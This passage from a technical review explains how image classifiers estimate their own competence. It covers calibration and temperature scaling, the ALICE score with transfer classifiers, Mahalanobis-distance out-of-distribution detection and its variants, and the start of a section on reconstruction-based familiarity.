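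In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues trained logistic regression on feature vectors from 16 image networks, using four sets of satellite and aerial images. On ordinary test images, the ECE averaged 3.4% for networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 3.8% for networks pretrained on everyday photographs. A baseline with random filters had almost the same ECE, 3.9%, though its accuracy was about ten points lower. So logistic regression can give fairly well-calibrated probabilities even on poor features. Calibration was worst when they trained on only 1% of the training data, which is consistent with the theorem.

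### The softmax score and temperature scaling

The network's own output layer has the same form as logistic regression, with weights, constants and a softmax function. But training adjusts this layer together with all the earlier ones, so there are far more parameters to fit the training data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that this can lead to overconfidence because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the probabilities more extreme.

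Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax function:

$$\hat q(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out validation images. Suppose a two-class network produces logits 4 apart on every validation image, for a softmax score of 0.98, but is right only 88% of the time. The loss is lowest when the score is 0.88, which requires halving the gap between the logits to 2, so $T = 2$. For a picture with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the same temperature lowers the top score from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the predicted class.

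Fitting a single number, the temperature, is often enough to calibrate a network's confidence. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, but the ECE rose to 25.5%. With a hundred classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and they had only 5,000 validation images to fit them. A transfer classifier on 512 features would have about 51,000 parameters, so it needs many more labeled images than temperature scaling does.

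Temperature scaling corrects the values of the scores but has little effect on their order. Chen and colleagues found that it barely changed the AUROC of their network's scores. Temperature scaling also assumes that each image has one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this is false where human annotators disagree.

### Checking the error for each possible label

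For a general error function, the ALICE score adds up the transfer classifier's probabilities for all the classes that, if true, would put the model's error below $\delta$. Rajendran and LeVine need no labeled data to compute this error, because their method supposes each class in turn to be the true one.

Suppose the model gives a hazy sign softmax scores of 0.85 for 50, 0.10 for 60 and 0.05 for 80, while the transfer classifier gives the same three values probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

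| Supposed true class | Cross-entropy error | Passes at $\delta = 0.2$ | Passes at $\delta = 2.5$ | Transfer classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | yes | yes | 0.60 |
| 60 | 2.30 | no | yes | 0.30 |
| 80 | 3.00 | no | no | 0.10 |

The estimate is 0.60 at the stricter tolerance and 0.90 at the looser one. If the model had given 50 a score of only 0.70, the smallest possible error would be 0.36. No class would then pass at $\delta = 0.2$, and the estimate would be zero regardless of the transfer classifier's output.

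Under 0-1 error, only the predicted class $\hat c$ passes, so the sum reduces to $\hat p(\hat c \mid h)$, the estimate Pohland and Tomlin use.

### Tests on badly and well trained models

Rajendran and LeVine tested the ALICE score on models they had deliberately underfitted (trained too little), models trained in ways meant to cause overfitting, and well-trained versions. Most were simple models for DIGITS, a small set of handwritten digits. The exception was VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. They used cross-entropy as the error function. For each of 100 evenly spaced values of the tolerance $\delta$, they computed the average precision with which each score ranked competent predictions above the others. The table gives the mean over all tolerances, averaged over ten trials.

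| Model | Accuracy | Softmax | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, underfitted | 12.1% | 0.049 | 0.505 | 0.999 |
| Small neural network, well trained | 89.8% | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Small neural network, overfitted | 9.7% | 0.532 | 0.768 | 0.996 |
| Random forest, underfitted | 56.3% | 0.824 | 0.504 | 0.999 |
| Random forest, well trained | 93.0% | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.999 |
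| Support vector machine, underfitted | 63.0% | 0.995 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| Support vector machine, well trained | 98.4% | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Support vector machine, overfitted | 25.8% | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.981 |
| VGG16, underfitted | 8.8% | 0.899 | 0.292 | 0.913 |
| VGG16, well trained | 49.8% | 0.975 | 0.604 | 0.978 |
| VGG16, overfitted | 28.2% | 0.659 | 0.665 | 0.738 |

ALICE's largest gains over softmax are on models that are hardly usable. On the well-trained VGG16, its lead of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between trials. The comparison also somewhat favors ALICE, because its score takes each tolerance into account while the other two methods use the same ranking for every tolerance.

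Rajendran and LeVine repeated the test without the error check, and the result fell to 0.054 for the underfitted small network and 0.086 for the well-trained VGG16. They take this as evidence that the check is necessary. But without the check, the transfer classifier's probabilities add up to one, so only the in-distribution probability remains. The test therefore removes the whole estimate of conditional correctness and can't show how much the check alone contributes.

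In another experiment they removed 95% of the CIFAR-10 training images for the last five classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), leaving about 250 per class. They trained VGG16 on the remaining images and tested it on the usual balanced test set. All the scores did similarly well on the five common classes. On the rare classes, softmax and the Trust Score did poorly, while ALICE did about as well as on the common ones. The feature vectors may still have separated trucks from cars even where the output layer scored cars higher, and the transfer classifier may have used those vectors better than the output layer did.

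### The accuracy of the second classifier

The underfitted network's 0.999 arises because the transfer classifier has, in effect, solved the task itself. Rajendran and LeVine also trained logistic regression directly as a digit classifier, and it was 94.6% accurate. The transfer classifier works from the underfitted network's features, so its accuracy may have been different, but it was probably far above 12%. When the network calls a 3 a 7, such a classifier gives "7" almost no probability, so the score is rightly close to zero, but anyone with access to that classifier would do better to use its answers.

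The Trust Score also compares a prediction with labeled examples, and it can benefit in the same way. On a small network with 15.8% accuracy, its average precision under 0-1 error was 0.996, compared with 0.984 for ALICE and 0.178 for softmax. But on a support vector machine of similar accuracy, its average precision was only 0.106, while ALICE's was 0.983.

A second classifier adds much less when the network is strong. Logistic regression on the feature vectors from the last layer before the output is a refitted copy of the output layer, so if that layer is already well fitted, the two should nearly agree. They will also share many errors. If a blurred 80 has a feature vector in the middle of those for the 30s, both will classify it as a 30 with high confidence.

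Rajendran and LeVine test this directly in their appendix, using a model that is itself a logistic regression. They drew points from two overlapping classes on a line and varied the overlap. With half of the range overlapping, the model was 73% accurate, and both softmax and ALICE had an average precision of 0.960. At every other degree of overlap, the two scores were within 0.001 of each other. On CIFAR-100, ALICE's lead over softmax for another network, ResNet50, shrank from 0.186 after one pass through the training data to 0.014 after a hundred. They note that the improvement gets smaller as accuracy rises.

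ALICE sometimes keeps its lead over softmax. Under 0-1 error, a VGG16 with 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 had an average precision of 0.803 with softmax and 0.871 with ALICE. Earlier in training, at 51.3% accuracy, the figures were 0.845 and 0.873. The extra training improved the network's predictions but made its softmax ranking worse, and refitting the last layer may have partly reversed that decline.

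Chen and colleagues' experiment with probes in every layer fits this pattern. With clean labels, the logistic regression version of their meta-model had an AUROC of 0.88, slightly below the softmax score's. It helped only when wrong training labels had reduced the network's accuracy from 90.4% to 77.4%. The meta-model learned from equally noisy labels, so a second classifier can help without better data.

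Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a similar pattern in larger networks. They tested scores that compare an image's feature vector with those of training images. When they used such a score alone, comparing the image only with training images of the predicted class, rather than with all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with softmax, this gain fell to about 0.2 points, because softmax already contained most of the same information about the classes. Across two versions of one network, their final method added 0.42 points where softmax ranked predictions less well and 0.08 points where it ranked them better.

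A second classifier helps more if it uses different features. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) check CLIP's predictions with a separate image network. They average the feature vectors of 16 labeled images per class, measure how similar a new image is to the average for the predicted class, and add this similarity to CLIP's softmax score. The sum is no longer a probability, but it ranks predictions better than the existing scores they compared it with, by up to 9.14 points of AUROC. Using the same class averages to help make the predictions also raised CLIP's accuracy by 5.65% on average, so here too, information that exposes a model's errors could have prevented some of them.

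### Calibration of current models on familiar data

For a strong classifier, the choice between a transfer classifier and the model's own scores depends largely on how well calibrated those scores are. According to *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), researchers considered neural networks poorly calibrated in 2017 but well calibrated in 2021.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer networks are underconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate but had an ECE of 9.4% because its scores were too low. An older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. For a lower bound on competence, underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it makes the product smaller.

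These results don't hold in every field. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining small local patterns, were consistently better calibrated than transformers. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, but less well on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

Many current systems train only a linear output layer on top of a large pretrained network. Such a model is already logistic regression on fixed features, so a transfer classifier fitted to the same features and data would merely duplicate it. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) calls temperature scaling the strongest of the calibration methods for these systems that need little computation. Temperature scaling can still make the ECE slightly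 worse, as it did for a linear classifier of pet breeds in *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026). But *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that a correction fitted on validation images generally holds for new images from the same distribution.

CLIP needs a temperature from the start because its logits are similarities between the image and each class name, which lie between −1 and 1. If two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, a plain softmax gives the first a probability of 0.51, while dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 gives 0.99. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarities of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, produce almost uniform probabilities.

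With its usual temperature, CLIP is fairly well calibrated. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% over eleven datasets, ranging from 1.6% to 9.1%. Adapting the model can worsen its calibration. Prompt tuning replaces the words around each class name with numbers learned from labeled examples, and one such method, CoOp, raised the ECE to 12.5% on classes absent from those examples. *M-PFT* (2026) links the resulting overconfidence to tuned class representations that drift from the originals.

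Adapting a model can make it more accurate but less well calibrated. *D-TPT* (2025) found this for a method that tunes the prompt on unlabeled test images. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), another method of adapting to test images raised CLIP's accuracy on four ImageNet variants from 57% to 63%, but also raised its ECE from 5% to 28%. Developers therefore need to recheck a model's calibration after adapting it.

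Multimodal language models answer questions about images in words and need no fixed list of classes. Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer, the agreement between repeated answers, or a confidence score that the model generates when prompted. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) combines word probabilities with the generated score, then calibrates the result because language models are often overconfident.

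## How is the chance that an input is familiar estimated with Gaussians?

The other factor in the competence score is the in-distribution probability. To estimate it, developers usually describe where the feature vectors of the training images lie and measure how far a new image's vector is from them. Rajendran and LeVine, and Pohland and Tomlin, both do this with Gaussians, which are many-dimensional bell curves, but they convert the distances into a probability differently.

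### From feature vectors to distances

To fit a Gaussian to a class, developers average the feature vectors of its training images, which gives the centre $\mu_c$. They then compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread around the centre. The matrix has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how strongly two features rise and fall together. With $N$ training images, $N_c$ of them in class $c$,

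$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

In this version all classes share one covariance matrix, so their Gaussians differ only in their means. Adding up the Gaussians, each weighted by its class's share of the training set, gives a Gaussian mixture that estimates $p_{\text{in}}$, the density of the training distribution.

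Most detectors don't compute the mixture's density. They use the Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector $h$ to each centre,

$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)},$$

or its square.

Suppose a class is centred at (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the centre in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 4. If the class is Gaussian, 13.5% of its members have a Mahalanobis distance above 2, and about 3 in 10,000 have one above 4. Correlation also affects the distance. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the point (2, 2) follows the trend and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) goes against it and has a distance of 6.3.

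Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for neural networks. They score an input by its squared distance to the nearest class centre. Their reason for expecting Gaussian features comes from the algebra of the softmax function. Up to a constant, the logarithm of a class's weighted Gaussian density is

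$$-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c ,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training set. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute class probabilities. The rest is linear in $h$, exactly like a logit. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix therefore lead to a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier might in turn be Gaussian. This doesn't follow strictly, because other distributions lead to the same classifier. But the algebra does show what the distance adds. The term that cancels is the one that grows as $h$ moves away from all the classes at once, so the softmax score discards it and the Mahalanobis distance keeps it.

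They also found that assigning each image to its nearest centre was about as accurate as the network's own output layer. This is good evidence that the classes form separate clusters, but weaker evidence that the clusters are Gaussian. The shape matters because a detector depends on the tails, meaning how often a familiar input falls far from its centre.

The full detector also alters the pixels slightly to reduce the distance, much as ODIN alters them to raise the softmax score, and combines distances from several layers. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the unfamiliar images. The middle column is the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

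| Score | SVHN images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last inner layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, with altered pixels | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis, with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis, with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

Rajendran and LeVine use only the last inner layer and do not describe any change to the pixels, so the third row is closest to their method. The method in that row performs clearly better than softmax but clearly worse than ODIN.

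### The share of training distances that are larger

Rajendran and LeVine fit a Gaussian to the training inputs that the model assigns to each class, whether or not it is right. For a new input they compute the distance $d_j$ to each Gaussian and find the share of training distances to the same Gaussian that are larger. Their estimate is the largest of these shares:

$$\hat P(D \mid x) = \max_j \big(1 - \mathrm{CDF}_{\beta_j}(d_j)\big),$$

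where $\beta_j$ is the distribution of the training distances to Gaussian $j$, and the CDF gives the share of them that are no larger than $d_j$. If 50 out of 1,000 training distances are larger than the new one, the share is 0.05.

This share is a p-value. It estimates how often a familiar input would be at least this unusual, whereas $P(D \mid x)$ is the probability that an input this unusual is familiar, which also depends on the base rate of familiar inputs. If a robot never leaves the roads where its training photographs were taken, every sign it sees is familiar and $P(D \mid x)$ is always 1. But one sign in twenty will still have a share below 0.05, provided the training distances come from signs of the same class.

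The share also depends heavily on which inputs' distances go into $\beta_j$. Suppose first that $\beta_j$ uses only the distances of the class's own members. A new 30 sign is equally likely to take any place when the class's members are ranked by distance, so its share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average share of a familiar input is then 0.5. (Taking the maximum over classes changes this little if the classes are well separated, because the sign is far from the other Gaussians.) A model that is right on 98% of familiar inputs would have an average competence score of about 0.49 on them.

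However, Rajendran and LeVine write that they compute "the distance of each training point" to the Gaussian, which suggests that $\beta_j$ covers the whole training set. With ten balanced classes, nine tenths of those points belong to other classes and normally lie farther away than any member of the Gaussian's own class. A familiar input's share is then spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. With $K$ balanced classes, the lower end is $1 - 1/K$, or 0.99 for a hundred classes.

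This makes the scores of familiar inputs look much more sensible, but it also raises the scores of unfamiliar ones. Suppose that the members of each of ten classes lie within 5 units of their centre, and that members of other classes are at least 20 units from it. An unfamiliar input 10 units from one centre is then at least twice as far out as any member of that class. Its share is 0 when it is compared with only those members, but 0.9 when it is compared with the whole training set. Any input between 5 and 20 units from its nearest centre also gets a share of 0.9. With a conditional correctness of 0.95, the competence score would be about 0.86 for an input that plainly doesn't belong to the class.

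An advantage of shares is that the ranking argument doesn't require Gaussian features. If the features have heavy tails, the training distances do too, and a familiar input's share is still uniformly distributed when the input is compared with members of its own class.

The argument does require that the comparison images be as new to the fitted Gaussian as the test image is, and training images are not. The centre and covariance matrix adapt to them, which makes their distances too short. For Gaussian features we can work out by how much. If a class has $n$ training images and $m$ features, and its own covariance matrix, the squared distance averages exactly $m$ over the training images and

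$$m\,\frac{n+1}{n-m-2}$$

over new images of the same class. With 512 features and 5,000 images, the averages are 512 and 571. That may look like a small difference, but only about 3% of the training images have a squared distance above 571. A perfectly ordinary new image would thus get a share of about 0.03, where it ought to get 0.5. Measuring the comparison distances on held-out images removes the problem. Sharing one covariance matrix across ten such classes nearly removes it, since the average for new images then falls below 520.

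### Logistic regression on the distances

Pohland and Tomlin use the distances to all the class centres as the input to a second logistic regression, separate from the transfer classifier. It learns a weight $a_c$ for each distance and a constant $b$:

$$\hat P(D \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_c a_c d_c)}} .$$

The Gaussian estimate changes smoothly with the pixels, whereas a share of training distances changes in small steps. Smoothness matters because the derivative of the competence score is later used to find the parts of an image that cause a low score.

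Logistic regression must be trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In describing the score, Pohland and Tomlin do not say where the unfamiliar examples come from. This gap is important because the fitted weights depend on those examples, and their proportion in the training data determines the base rate built into the output.

Lee and colleagues found that the choice of examples can matter a lot. They also fit a logistic regression to distances, in their case to combine the network's layers. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, they tuned the detector with 1,000 SVHN images and tested it on SVHN. It had an AUROC of 0.984 and accepted 8.1% of SVHN's house numbers as familiar. When they instead tuned it with adversarial examples, which are familiar images with small changes meant to fool the network, the AUROC fell to 0.844 and the detector accepted 58.1% of the house numbers. The drop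 was much smaller in most of their other tests.

There is also a geometric problem that no choice of examples can solve. Put two class centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and compare the first centre with the midpoint, (2, 0):

| Point | Distance to first centre | Distance to second centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First centre (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Midpoint (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

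The sums are equal at the class centres and at the midpoint between them, even though a centre is as familiar as a point can be and the midpoint may be far from any training example. Unequal weights don't solve this, because the weighted sum at the midpoint, $2a_1 + 2a_2$, is the average of the sums at the first and second centres, $4a_2$ and $4a_1$. The logistic function increases with the sum, so the midpoint always scores at least as high as one of the centres, and there is no choice of weights for which both centres are accepted and the midpoint is rejected.

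More classes can make this worse. With ten class centres, all 4 units apart, the distances from an input to the centres add up to 36 if the input is at a centre and 31.7 if it is midway between two of them. A regression that gives the ten distances equal weight and treats a larger sum as less familiar will therefore rate the midpoint as more familiar than any class centre.

The product partly makes up for this, because the transfer classifier's probability for the predicted class will be near 0.5 at the midpoint. That is still too high if the input belongs to no listed class. Using only the smallest distance, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids the problem, since it is 0 at the centre and 2 at the midpoint. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of the class distances, which is 4 at the centre and 0 at the midpoint. But variance alone can't distinguish the centre from a distant point such as (−100,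 0), whose distances of 100 and 104 also have a variance of 4.

### The test on house numbers

Rajendran and LeVine tested their estimate on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. They used an error function that is 0 if the true class is on the network's list of classes and 1 if it isn't. Every listed class then passes the error check, so the ALICE score equals the estimated in-distribution probability. The table gives each score's average precision in ranking CIFAR-10 images above SVHN images.

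| Share of CIFAR-10 images | Softmax | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.458 | 0.518 | 0.868 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.946 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.970 |
| 70% | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.985 |
| 90% | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.997 |

A random ordering would score about the same as the share in the first column, so the rows can't be compared. ALICE is clearly ahead within each row. Rajendran and LeVine also report that ALICE's score without its in-distribution factor has an average precision of exactly 0.500 at equal shares. But under this error function, the score without that factor is 1 for every image, so the result follows from the formula and isn't evidence that the factor works well.

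A reviewer of Rajendran and LeVine's submission thought an earlier version of the test was too easy. It mixed colour photographs from CIFAR-100 with grey handwritten digits from MNIST, so a detector could tell them apart by colour. The reviewer suggested testing CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Both sets of images in the published test are in colour, but the objection still partly applies, because photographs of house numbers look very little like photographs of animals and vehicles.

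Later results suggest that the method that does better on an easy test can do worse on a harder one. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested SwinV2-B, an image network that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images also accepted. A random score would have a rate of 95%. On iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, the rate was 3.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and 21.1% for softmax. On SSB-Hard, whose classes are closely related to ImageNet's, it was 81.4% for the distance and 63.8% for softmax.

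### Too many directions and too few images

A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 different entries, and one for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million. A matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so with 512 features a separate matrix for each class can't be inverted without adjustment. This is a practical reason to share one matrix across classes, even if the classes differ in shape. According to Müller and Hein, nobody has yet adapted fuller Gaussian mixtures to already trained networks at the scale of ImageNet.

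Even an invertible matrix can be a poor estimate, and taking the inverse magnifies some of the errors. We can write the squared distance as a sum over the directions in which the data vary independently,

$$d_c^2 = \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the deviation from the centre along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. The directions with the smallest variances get the largest weights. If the true variance is 0.04 but the estimate is 0.01, a deviation of 0.4 adds 16 to the squared distance when it should add 4.

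*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studies text classifiers with only five training examples per class. Computing the covariance from 60 examples gave poor detection, so the researchers turned to robust estimators, which cope better when features far outnumber examples. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD case at all the thresholds tested, the best result of any method, but it tended to overfit the calibration set. The paper warns that an unstable inverse covariance can cause a detector to reject successful runs merely because they look different.

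A few odd training images can cause the opposite error. If they lie in the direction of some unfamiliar inputs, they stretch the Gaussian that way and make those inputs seem closer. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) corrects the covariance matrix to counter this.

Training can also leave too little variation to measure. The centres of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ dimensions. If training pulls every image's features almost onto their class centre, nearly all the variance lies in those few dimensions, and the network represents little else about the image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes this in networks trained on a single kind of image and concludes that distance scores fail there. It proposes changing the training, with a second network as a teacher, because a better distance can't recover information the features have lost.

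### Features that are not Gaussian

Müller and Hein tested the shared-covariance detector's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Neither holds for SwinV2-B. Its feature vectors have 1,024 entries, and if they were Gaussian, their lengths would vary little within a class, because so many small contributions average out. The actual lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. The classes also differed in spread. On a measure of how far each class's variances depart from the shared ones, SwinV2-B scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance was known to work well.

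The varying lengths distort the distances. Images with short feature vectors tended to have small distances whether they were familiar or not, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar images. Plain black or single-coloured images are an extreme case, since they activate the network only weakly. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of synthetic images that should be trivial to detect as unfamiliar, and counted a failure when more than 10% of a set was accepted as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a CLIP network. This is worrying for a robot, because a covered lens or a dead camera also produces a nearly uniform picture.

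The fix is to divide all feature vectors by their lengths, which keeps only their direction, before fitting the Gaussians and measuring distances. Both networks then passed all 17 tests. SwinV2-B's false positive rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's classes, from which researchers had removed mislabeled images of familiar objects.

Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, dates from 2021. It fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the squared distance to it:

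$$d_c^2 - d_0^2 .$$

If both Gaussians fit well, this difference is a constant plus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the broad Gaussian's density to the class Gaussian's density. Using the difference therefore treats the broad Gaussian as $p_{\text{out}}$ in Bayes' rule, and assumes that unfamiliar inputs are spread out roughly like the whole training set. This assumption may be reasonable for unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, which are the inputs the variant was meant for.

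Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make the correction for length adjustable by replacing each feature vector $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length. They choose $\beta$ for each network from two measurements made only on familiar images: the number of directions in which nearby feature vectors differ, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest.

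The table compares these methods by their average false positive rate on the same five unfamiliar sets, with ImageNet as the familiar set. The 44 networks are from Müller and Hein, and the 12 are from Janiak and colleagues.

| Score | 44 networks | 12 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
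| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 36.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 36.1% |
| Mahalanobis, adjustable length | – | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, adjustable length | – | 35.8% |

Normalizing features to unit length helps a great deal on the larger collection and only slightly on the smaller one. The average over the 44 networks includes some for which the plain distance failed badly. For one ResNet-50 with an unusual training method, the plain distance accepted 95.5% of unfamiliar images, no better than chance, and normalization reduced this to 44.5%. In a few networks the feature lengths were not a problem to begin with, and normalization made results slightly worse. For one large vision transformer, the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose from 21.0% to 23.9%.

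The choice of network affects the results more than the choice of variant. Across the 12 networks, results for the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%, and Janiak and colleagues found that a network's accuracy is a poor predictor of its result. They also found that the best $\beta$ differs from one unfamiliar set to another, so a value chosen from familiar images can't be the best for all of them.

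If a competence score is built on shares of held-out familiar images, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs corresponds to a share of 0.05. Even the best methods in the table would give about a third of the unfamiliar images a share above 0.05, so those images' distances would not mark them as more unusual than 95% of familiar images.

If the features aren't Gaussian, another option is to use a method that makes no assumption about the shape of a class. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) proposes the local outlier factor, which compares how densely training examples surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. In many of the paper's comparisons, it did better than the Mahalanobis distance. In the table, however, the distance to the nearest training images, a simpler method that also assumes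 no shape, did worse than the Gaussians on both collections of networks.

### Unfamiliar inputs among familiar features

All these repairs assume that unfamiliar inputs have unusual feature vectors, but some don't. In Li and colleagues' study, the feature vectors of cats and dogs overlapped, so no measure of distance could have separated them.

Often, though, the features do contain the difference, but the distance obscures it. In four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used examples of familiar and unfamiliar images to find the directions in feature space that best separated the two. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. A real detector can't choose directions this way because it has no unfamiliar examples, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

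They also found that Gaussians that fit the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. As they did this, the Gaussians fit the familiar images steadily worse but detected unfamiliar ones steadily better. On CIFAR-10, however, Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the ordinary one.

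A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how this can happen. Familiar points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar points follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A Gaussian centred at 0 fits the familiar points perfectly, and the distance from its centre gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If we move the centre far to the left, the Gaussian fits the familiar points very badly, but AUROC rises to 0.92 because points at a larger distance are now farther to the right, where the unfamiliar points are. The best centre depends on where the unfamiliar points lie, and the familiar data contain no information about that.

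Some unfamiliar inputs even have a smaller Mahalanobis distance than familiar ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of brain activity that the researchers had altered. The Mahalanobis distance did better than the methods based on the network's predictions when the researchers resampled the signal or shuffled its channels. But when they applied a filter that removes slow waves, the distance's AUROC fell to 0.321 in one test and 0.252 in another, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The filtered recordings were usually closer to the class centres than the unaltered ones. The cause may be similar to that for the black images, since removing part of a signal can leave the network with less to respond to.

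Features from earlier layers can help, because they retain details that the last layers discard. Lee and colleagues found that distances at lower layers were often better at detecting unfamiliar images, and *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, including intermediate layers improves on the last layer alone. Rajendran and LeVine also compared layers and got their best results from the last inner layer, but they were evaluating the whole competence score rather than familiarity alone. The transfer classifier benefits from that layer because the classes are easiest to tell apart there. The two factors don't have to use the same features, so a system could estimate conditional correctness from the last inner layer and familiarity from earlier ones.

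## What changes when familiarity is measured by reconstruction error?

Gaussian methods measure unfamiliarity in a network's feature vectors, so they miss whatever the network has discarded. Reconstruction error is measured on the pixels instead, using an autoencoder. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train the two together to make the copy as close to the original as possible. The remaining difference is the reconstruction loss, usually the average squared difference between pixels. An autoencoder trained on familiar images learns to compress only images like those, so developers hope it will copy unfamiliar ones badly.

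*PaRCE* (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation; Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) uses the reconstruction loss to estimate the probability that an image is in-distribution. Its encoder has the same architecture as the classifier, and its decoder reverses that architecture. Pohland and Tomlin argue that a low loss therefore shows that the classifier's features represent the image well. This argument is strongest if the encoder also shares the classifier's weights, because two different images with the same feature vector would then get the same reconstruction, which could not match both. If the encoder learns its own weights, it may keep details that the classifier ignores, so a low loss is weaker evidence about the classifier.

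### From a loss to a probability

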